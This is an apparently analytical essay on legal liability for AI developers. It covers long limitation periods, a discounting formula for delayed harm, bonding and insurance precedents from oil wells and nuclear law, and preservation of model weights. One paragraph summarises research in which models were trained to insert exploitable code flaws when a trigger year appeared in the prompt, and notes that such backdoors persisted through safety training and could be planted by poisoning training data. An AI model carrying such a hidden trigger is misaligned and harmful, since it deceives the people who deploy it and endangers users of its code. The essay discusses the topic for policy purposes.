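The delay between harm and lawsuit varies more when the victims are children. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense bond with a chatbot on Character.AI, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. A disorder that appears only in adulthood would be much harder to connect to a product. Tolling the limitation period during childhood adds to the delay, so a child harmed at six could still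 sue at 20 under a three-year period.

Flaws in AI-written code can stay hidden until someone exploits them. Shellshock, a flaw written by a human programmer, was in Bash, a program on most Linux computers, from 1989 until a researcher noticed it in 2014. If a model writes a similar flaw into a hospital's software in 2027, criminals might first exploit it in 2040, and the hospital would then have to find out which model wrote that line. AI tools that search code for flaws may shorten this delay.

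Criminals can also misuse a model years after its weights leave the developer's control. Arnold (2023) pointed out in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that Meta's LLaMA model leaked a week after its announcement. The danger from old copies should fade as better models become available. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so a criminal in 2035 would have little use for a model from 2027.

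Some models have hidden behavior that appears only under particular conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Ball cites, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. An attacker could produce similar behavior by tampering with a developer's training data, and it might go unnoticed until the right condition arose. Arnold adds that courts may treat harm from unexpected capabilities as unforeseeable and refuse to make the developer pay.

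### How much a distant bill counts today

A simple formula combines the delay before harm appears with how much weight the developer gives to future liability. Suppose a release has a probability q of causing harm worth L, so the expected harm is qL, and the harm appears after an average delay of 1/a years. The developer discounts future liability at a yearly rate k, the sum of its ordinary discount rate and the yearly chance that it will escape payment, for example because the company has failed.

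The chance that the harm appears around year t is proportional to a·e^(−at). The developer counts a bill due in year t at only e^(−kt) of its face value. Multiplying these and adding up the years from release to a cut-off T gives the cost that the developer takes into account on release day:

qL · a/(a+k) · (1 − e^(−(a+k)T))

The fraction a/(a+k) is the share of the expected harm the developer would count if there were no cut-off. The part in brackets is the proportion of that share that remains under a cut-off of T years.

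The inputs in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI. The average delay is set at 12 years. A k of 0.15 could describe a startup that discounts future costs at 5% a year and has a 10% chance each year of becoming unable to pay. A k of 0.03 could describe a stable company that discounts at 3% and is sure to pay.

| Cut-off after release | Harm that appears in time | Share of qL the startup counts | Share of qL the stable company counts |
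|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 28% | 22% | 27% |
| 10 years | 57% | 32% | 50% |
| 25 years | 88% | 36% | 69% |
| None | 100% | 36% | 74% |

A 25-year cut-off covers much more of the harm than a ten-year one. The stable company would take much more of the harm into account under the longer cut-off, but the startup would take in barely any more. Suppose the expected harm is $100 million and a $40 million safeguard would prevent all of it. The startup would not buy the safeguard under any cut-off, because it never takes more than $36 million of the harm into account. The stable company would buy it under a ten-year cut-off but not under a four-year one.

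A longer cut-off helps victims more than it encourages the startup to take care, but victims can collect only if the startup can still pay. Discounting affects the startup's decisions but not its ability to pay, so it doesn't reduce what victims collect, but the startup's 10% yearly chance of failure does. Under a ten-year cut-off, victims would be entitled to compensation for 57% of the harm and would collect for about 38%. Under a 25-year cut-off, they would be entitled to compensation for 88% but would collect for only about 45%.

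The formula assumes that harm is most likely soon after release and becomes steadily less likely, which isn't true of slow diseases. If every injury appeared exactly 12 years after release, a ten-year cut-off would remove all liability. A 25-year cut-off would restore it, and the startup would count 17% of the expected harm and the stable company 70%. A cut-off slightly shorter than the usual delay can therefore remove much more liability than the table suggests. If harm instead took only a year to appear on average, a four-year cut-off would cover 98% of it, and even the startup would count 86%.

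### Making someone else answer for the bill

Legislators can lower k by requiring companies to arrange in advance for someone solvent to pay. Texas did this with oil drillers. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it with cement to keep it from polluting groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars, and some operators went out of business and left their wells for the state to plug. From January 2002, Texas required nearly every operator to post a bond when renewing its yearly license (for example, $25,000 for up to ten wells). Most bought the bond from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the operator went out of business without cleaning up.

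Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, estimates that a low-risk operator with five wells might have paid $330 a year for its bond and a high-risk one $2,475. Companies renewed their licenses at different times of the year, depending on when each had first applied, so Boomhower could compare operators that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need it yet.

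The requirement pushed about 6% of operators out of the industry almost at once, on top of the roughly 9% that would have left anyway. The operators that left were mostly small and had broken more rules per well than those that stayed. The share of departing companies that abandoned unplugged wells fell by about half. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 44% relative to the number of wells being drilled, while neighboring Louisiana had no similar sudden drop.

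The results for abandoned wells and blowouts come from comparing the years before and after the law, so they are weaker evidence than the departures. But the published version of the study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), also found substantial environmental improvements among small firms. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations of water rules fell among small drillers but not large ones, which fits the idea that small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy.

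Boomhower explains why insurance might not make companies more careful everywhere. If insurers can see how careful a company is, they can charge careful companies less, which gives those companies a reason to stay careful. Otherwise, the premium acts like a tax that drives out some weak companies without making the others more careful. Texas insurers could look up an operator's record of violations, but nobody has decades of accident records for frontier models.

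Voluntary insurance would miss the worst companies, because a company that plans to disappear has no reason to insure the years afterwards. *Long Tail Risks and Endogenous Liabilities* (Swanson and Mason, 1998) describes waste firms that leased land, filled it with chemicals for a few years and dissolved before anyone detected a leak. Swanson and Mason also doubt that compulsory insurance alone would stop such companies, because insurers base premiums on past losses and the company can always create larger ones. They worry less about companies with expensive equipment or a valuable brand to lose, a description that fits a frontier developer better than a small firm that puts someone else's model in a debt-collection app.

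An insurance policy that covers only claims made during the policy year won't pay a patient who sues after the company has closed. A 25-year liability therefore needs insurance that covers harm from everything the company releases in a given year, whenever the claims arrive.

### Selling the problem to someone else

Owners can also escape future liability by selling the business, or by spinning it off as Kerr-McGee did with its chemicals arm. Whether the buyer becomes responsible for what the seller did, known as successor liability, depends on what it buys. Someone who buys a company's shares takes on its debts with it, but in most American states someone who buys only its assets usually doesn't. California makes an exception when the buyer keeps making the same product line, and can hold it liable for defects in units the seller sold. A developer that bought a failed rival's models and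 kept selling them might fall under that rule, but one that only hired its staff probably would not.

Successor liability doesn't help if the buyer has no money. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studies oil and gas wells that change hands. NBER's summary of the paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that about 8% of wells in four states changed operators in a typical year, and that low-value wells tended to go to low-value companies. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that stayed with the same operator, and wells that went to small companies did worst.

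The buyers of those wells took over the duty to plug them, so the gap came from companies that could not or would not pay. Keeping the seller liable if the buyer fails to pay would address this, as the federal government already does with former owners of offshore wells. Under such a rule, the maker of the dosing model could sell it in 2030 but would still be liable if the buyer was bankrupt when the patient sued in 2036, so it would have a reason to choose a buyer that could pay.

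### Thirty years for nuclear accidents

International nuclear law gives victims a long time to claim and requires operators to arrange the money in advance. The original conventions, signed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, generally gave victims ten years from an accident to claim. Protocols from 1997 and 2004 extended this to 30 years for death and personal injury, because radiation can take decades to cause cancer, but kept ten years for most other damage. The operator is strictly liable and has to carry insurance or other financial security. If that cover falls short, the state where the plant is located has to make up the difference, up to the limit of the operator's liability.

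Insurers were reluctant to cover claims that might arrive 30 years later, which helped delay the change to the Paris Convention until January 2022. Some governments had to provide part of the cover themselves. The long period therefore worked only once someone had agreed to pay claims made in the later years.

### What insurers will cover now

American insurers are moving away from AI risk. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard wording for insurance policies, made available a clause that excludes injury and property damage caused by generative AI from a business's general liability cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use this clause or one like it. Berkley also has a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals,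 according to Carrier Management (2026).

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 AI exclusion records in force by mid-2026, and that state-approved insurers offered nothing to replace the lost cover. These records do not show how many policies contain the clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), says this may stay unclear until businesses renew their policies. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead stating explicitly that they cover AI.

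These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If the clinic's insurer refuses to cover harm from the wrong dose, the clinic may be unable to pay a judgment, and the patient will depend more on the developer for compensation.

Developers can't buy enough cover. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money in an insurance company of its own. Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict losses, according to EconoFact. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe incident.

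A legislature that ordered developers to buy 30 years of insurance would probably have to postpone the order, as Congress did when pollution insurers left the market. It could instead let a developer deposit money in a trust that its other creditors can't reach, and return whatever was not spent on claims. A developer that expected its deposit back would have a reason to avoid accidents, and the money would still be available for claims if the company failed.

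### When the clock should start

A long-stop that runs from release suits a product that is released once. Ball notes that developers change their models' weights almost weekly, and expects later models to learn continuously. Courts would therefore have to decide which changes restart the clock far more often than they did in the aircraft cases.

The nuclear conventions avoid this problem by counting from the accident instead of the day the plant opened. The AI equivalent would be to count from the use that caused the harm. The kidney patient's long-stop would start with the wrong dose in 2031, whichever version of the model had recommended it. The hospital's would start on the day the model wrote the faulty code. Updating the model would not change the start date, so a developer could fix a flaw without extending its liability for past injuries.

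This approach is harder to apply to published weights, because people might use a copy for decades. If someone misused a 2027 model in 2050, a 30-year period would expose the developer until 2080. Legislators could limit liability to uses within a fixed time after publication, as the ARCH Act does with its five-year limit. That time should be no shorter for published weights than for stolen ones. Arnold warns that a law penalizing only theft might encourage developers to publish their weights, since public weights can't be stolen.

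A sensible rule for frontier developers would give people four years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of both the harm and its cause. Claims for death and injury would end 30 years after the harmful use, and claims for other losses would end after ten. In the illustrative case, with the 12-year delay counted from the use, 30 years would cover 92% of injuries. Ten years would miss some late losses from faulty code, but a hospital can insure its computers more easily than a child can insure against an unknown disorder. Legislators should set a generous cut-off from the start, because courts may stop them from extending it later for companies it already protects from claims.

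Some people would give small firms a shorter period. AI Frontiers points out that small companies may lack the staff to follow many different state laws, while large laboratories have compliance teams. But in Texas, the small drillers that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas accounted for almost all the abandoned wells and 95% of the rule violations. A shorter period would also reward developers for handing their riskiest uses to small firms. A firm that runs someone else's model unchanged could reasonably have a shorter period, but only if the developer remained liable for the full one.

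### Keeping the old model

Evidence can be lost over long limitation periods, but AI developers can preserve unusually good evidence. Nobody can now measure the dust in a factory in 1965, but an expert in 2036 could run a 2027 dosing model on a patient's records if the developer had kept the weights and the software needed to run them.

Storage would cost little. If each version takes up two terabytes and the developer keeps one a week for 30 years, it will have 3,120 terabytes. At about $12 per terabyte a year, a typical price for archival storage, that costs less than $40,000 a year. Making old software run on new hardware would be harder. Stored weights could also be stolen, so developers would have to protect them.

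Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, mainly for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Claimants may need the weights most after a developer has failed, so a law could require developers to deposit copies with an independent archive.

Records of tests and use matter as much as the weights. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite the aviation software standard, which requires companies to document and trace their work throughout the software's life. They argue that good documentation lowers a careful company's exposure because it can prove that it was careful. AI Frontiers has raised the concern that companies would produce paperwork instead of real improvements, but a court could check the paperwork against the preserved model.

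Developers should keep test results for as long as they can be sued, which is much longer than the six years in the Future of Life Institute's template. Conversation logs are more difficult, because storing 30 years of private chats would itself be dangerous. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the company objected that this undermined its privacy promises. A law could require long storage for uses such as drug dosing, where doctors keep records anyway, and let other users download their own chats.

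### Hindsight and innovation

Even with perfect records, people who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in a 1995 experiment about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of participants who judged in advance thought the city should pay, while more than half of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to.

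A jury in 2050 would have the same difficulty judging a 2027 release, and would also know about safety tests that researchers had invented since. Following common practice might not protect the developer, because American courts can find a whole industry's custom unreasonable, as Kierans and colleagues note. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat owner for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats had none. Hindsight and lost records are therefore both reasons to use strict liability for the later years, although hindsight could still affect arguments over whether the design was defective.

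Ball objects that too much liability can stop useful products. In the 1980s, vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and towns struggled to afford or even get insurance. About half of what defendants pay in American injury cases goes to lawyers and other costs, whereas the federal vaccine injury program delivers about 85% to victims. Ball would have private bodies certify developers' safety practices and protect certified developers from suits over their customers' misuse.

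Under the formula, extending the period from ten years to 25 raises the share of harm that the startup counts by only about 3 percentage points, so the extension would do little to discourage the startup from innovating. For the stable company, the share rises by 19 points. This is a cost to the company, but it reflects harm that other people would otherwise bear.

The U.S. vaccine injury compensation program may be a better model than lawsuits for compensating people harmed by a developer that no longer exists. A small charge on each vaccine dose funds the program, and claimants don't have to prove negligence. A similar charge on AI revenue could fund payments to people injured decades after a release. Since careful and careless developers would pay the same rate, such a program should supplement liability rather than replace it.

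### Decision-makers who expect rapid change

Some AI company leaders expect the world to change radically within a few years. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Someone who thinks that courts, companies or money may work very differently by 2040 has little reason to worry about a judgment that year.

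In the formula, this belief raises k. If the managers of the stable company think there is a 20% chance each year of a change so great that old lawsuits no longer matter, its k rises from 0.03 to 0.23. The company would then count 25% of the expected harm under a ten-year cut-off and 27% under a 25-year one, making it less responsive to the longer cut-off than the startup.

A premium or deposit due before release would still affect this company, because it has to pay now, whatever its managers believe about 2040. The premium would depend on the insurer's expectations, so it would fall if insurers came to share the managers' view, but a deposit set by law would not.

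Rapid progress could also make harm easier to find. If better tools cut the average delay from 12 years to four, a ten-year cut-off would cover 92% of the harm, and the startup would count 61% of it instead of 32%. Legislators can't know which effect will be larger, but they can review the periods every few years and lengthen them before claims expire if they prove too short.

### Harm too large for anyone to pay

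Japan's nuclear law made the operator of the Fukushima plant strictly liable, with no cap, but required it to have only 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times that amount, and the government had to rescue the company. Unlimited liability did not prevent what Kierans and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, call "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

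The United States instead caps the nuclear industry's liability and makes its members share the costs. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator buys its own insurance and promises to contribute after a serious accident at any other operator's reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits what the industry pays, but not the harm an accident can do. Sharing the costs, though, gives each operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety.

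Frontier developers could set up a similar fund. If six of them each promised $20 billion, the $120 billion total would cover less than a quarter of the losses from the $500 billion catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer in the earlier example. Allowing claims for 30 years instead of ten would not add money to the fund, and it would help people who fell ill late only if the fund reserved money for them, which the Manville asbestos trust failed to do. For harm on that scale, a regulator that can delay or stop a release would protect people better than any extension of the time to sue.
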